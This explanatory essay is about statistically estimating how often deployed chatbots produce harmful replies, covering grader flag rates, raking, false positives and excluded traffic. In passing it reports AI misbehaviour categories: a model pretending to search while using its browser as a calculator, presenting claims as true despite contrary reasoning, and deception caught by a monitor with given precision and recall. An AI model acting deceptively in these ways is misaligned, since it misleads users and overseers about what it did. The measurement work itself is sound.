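The rate of 5.2 harmful replies per 100,000 and the October figure of 10 messages per 100,000 with signs of psychosis or mania cover different periods, models and users, and are based on different definitions of the problem. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT mishandles half of those messages.

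The study's main purpose was to forecast such rates before a model's release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A provider could use these forecasts to plan an audit, for example to decide how many flagged replies it needs to label, but it should allow for large errors. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2.

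### What a random human audit would change

Williams and colleagues report flag rates. They say that OpenAI had previously validated the graders for its system cards, but they publish no comparison with human labels for the 20 categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with an automated fact-checker on 75% of claims, and that manual inspection suggested the fact-checker was often right when they disagreed. That comparison does not give the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, which matters most for a rare harm.

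The most common behaviour in the table, presenting information as true despite contrary reasoning, has a flag rate of 322 per 100,000. If the grader had 75% precision and 60% recall, the true rate would be about 403 per 100,000. With 700,000 graded replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.4 conversations in the study, the standard error of the flag rate is only about 7 per 100,000, so the flag rate would be about 12 standard errors below the true rate.

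A human audit of 2,000 replies would estimate the right quantity, but with much more sampling error:

| Method | Quantity estimated | Standard error per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader alone, 700,000 replies | Flag rate | 7 |
| Random human audit, IPW | Harm rate | 142 |
| Random human audit, raked to the flag total | Harm rate | 105 |
| Human audit stratified by flag, best split | Harm rate | 93 |

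Raking would remove about 45% of the variance, equivalent to 1.8 times as many labels. The gain in practice would be slightly smaller because raking would rely on only about six flagged replies. The auditors would also have to see the model's reasoning, because this behaviour depends on what the model concluded before it answered.

Raking works better for more common behaviours. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of replies. At that rate, a random audit of 2,000 replies would contain about 42 flagged ones. If the monitor's precision and recall in traffic matched the 81% and 84% that OpenAI measured on a test set, raking to the flag total would cut the standard error of the estimated deception rate from 0.31 to 0.18 percentage points.

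Unsafe help with self-harm is flagged in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so a random audit of 2,000 would usually contain no flagged replies. At that rate, about 26 of 700,000 replies would be flagged, and experts could read them all. That would measure the grader's precision well but give little information about the harm it missed. Even if experts found no harm in 2,000 unflagged replies, the 95% upper limit on missed harm would be 150 per 100,000, about 40 times the flag rate.

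OpenAI has other signals that could serve as auxiliary variables. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers designed for high recall, then uses a reasoning model to review what they select. If OpenAI kept the classifiers' scores for all traffic, it could rake the audit sample to their totals. OpenAI has also announced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose data for safety evaluation. Auditors could use such a method if they recorded each conversation's chance of being selected.

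A weaker signal would barely help. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. If 5% of conversations showed this mood change and 0.1% contained a given harm, the mood change would explain less than 0.01% of the harm's variance.

### Figures from other developers

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is the closest comparison from another developer's traffic. They also used automated classification, but they measured a different kind of harm and counted conversations, so their rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per reply.

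Public conversations allow more direct comparisons between models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They used the flag rates in these replies to predict those in real traffic, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. A behaviour had to occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample.

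Sheahan and Carroll then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in an assessment using Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed the order of five of the 105 pairs among all 15 models. Both judges came from OpenAI, however, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that these may favour the company's models. The judge also had no fixed definition of misbehaviour. The results can help rank models, but they don't estimate how often each model causes harm in use.

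If a developer published its own totals for topic, language and length, outside auditors could improve such estimates by raking public conversations to those totals. This would correct for the many short conversations in WildChat, where about two-thirds have at most two user messages, but it would not supply the long tasks with tools that WildChat lacks. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with such tasks than for other behaviours.

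### False positives and disagreements in the audit labels

Calibration weighting assumes that the audit labels are correct. If experts or a language model wrongly label some harmless outputs as harmful, raking scales up those mistakes along with the real cases. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate is 0.1%, the false positive rate is 0.1% and recall is 90%. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the apparent violations are false.

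At these rates, missed harm distorts the estimate less than false positives do. A labeller with 90% recall and no false positives would underestimate the rate by 10%, however rare the harm. The relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate falls.

By the rule of three, showing that a labeller's false positive rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. The check must also use a random sample of traffic, weighted in the same way as the audit, because labellers may make more mistakes on risky or popular content. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected violation rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the bias of the model's labels relative to human labels approaches the smallest change the system can detect for that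 policy.

A second review of only the outputs labelled harmful takes much less work, because an audit for a rare harm contains so few of them. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently, the measured rate in the example would fall from 0.19% to 0.081%. This is much closer to the true rate of 0.1%, though 19% too low because the second review also rejects some real cases. In practice, both reviewers are likely to mislabel some of the same borderline outputs. When the rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest sends the apparent violations that most influence its estimate to specialists.

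Experts can also disagree because the standard is unclear. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed on 71–77% of responses. If two reviewers made independent errors at the same rate on good and bad responses, 75% agreement would mean each was wrong about 15% of the time. A majority of three such reviewers would be wrong about 6% of the time. These responses came from difficult conversations, so the error rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, but the agreement figures are not enough to estimate it.

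When experts hold different standards, collecting more votes only shows which standard is more popular. A provider can have several experts label the same outputs and publish separate harm rates based on different thresholds, such as whether any, most, or all of the experts called an output harmful. If those rates differ by a factor of three, a narrow confidence interval around one of them would be misleading.

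Language-model labellers have the same problem. On Pinterest's difficult test cases for one policy, different models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. Changing the labeller can therefore change the measured rate even when the content stays the same.

### Missing traffic, new judges and repeated users

An audit can only represent traffic that had a chance of selection. In their main analysis, Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, the programming interface (API), the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. If such traffic made up 30% of the total and had a harm rate of 0.3%, while the rest had a rate of 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.16%. No weighting of the audited 70% could reveal the difference without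 further information.

A provider should at least count the interactions it excludes and state which traffic the harm rate covers. If it knows the topics or languages of the excluded traffic, it could rake the audit to totals for all traffic, but this assumes that excluded and included interactions with the same characteristics are equally likely to be harmful. Where its privacy terms permit, it could test that assumption by running the judge on the excluded traffic and keeping only the totals, though a small audit of that traffic would be better evidence.

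Changes to the judge matter more for raking than for sampling. Pinterest can draw Monday's sample with one risk model and Tuesday's with another, because it records the selection probabilities each time. Raking Monday's scores from the old model to totals from the new one would introduce bias, as with any mismatched auxiliary variable. The provider should record the judge's version and prompt with every score, and match totals separately for each version. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it computes the estimate with both old and new scores and checks that the results agree within sampling error.

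A new labeller can create a false trend even if the weights are right. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's results on its challenging test prompts because its graders had changed since the original system card. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in their forecasts by using the same graders before and after release. A provider that must change its labeller can relabel some older outputs with the new one to estimate how much of the apparent change comes from the labelling.

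Even if a few users account for most of the harm, the ordinary standard error from a random audit of individual replies correctly describes uncertainty about the audited week's log. It does not describe how much the rate will vary in later weeks. If 1,000 harmful replies came from 50 users with 20 each, chance variation in the number of such users could change the next week's total by about 14%, compared with about 3% for 1,000 independent cases. Williams and colleagues calculate their published error bars as if replies were independent, so the error bars don't include this variation.

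Resampling whole users and repeating the raking each time gives an interval that accounts for correlation among replies to the same user. If an audit selects users or conversations first and then labels several replies from each, even an interval for the logged replies alone needs this adjustment. Labelling only one or two replies per user makes better use of a small budget, as long as the weights account for the smaller chance of selection this gives each reply to a heavy user.

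Harm can also persist from day to day. Pinterest's alerts compare weekly averages, and Dobi and colleagues give a formula for how much correlation between days increases the variance of those averages. If every pair of days in a week had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 2.8 times that for independent days, and the smallest detectable change would be about 1.7 times as large. Dobi and colleagues therefore use past fluctuations to check what their system can detect.
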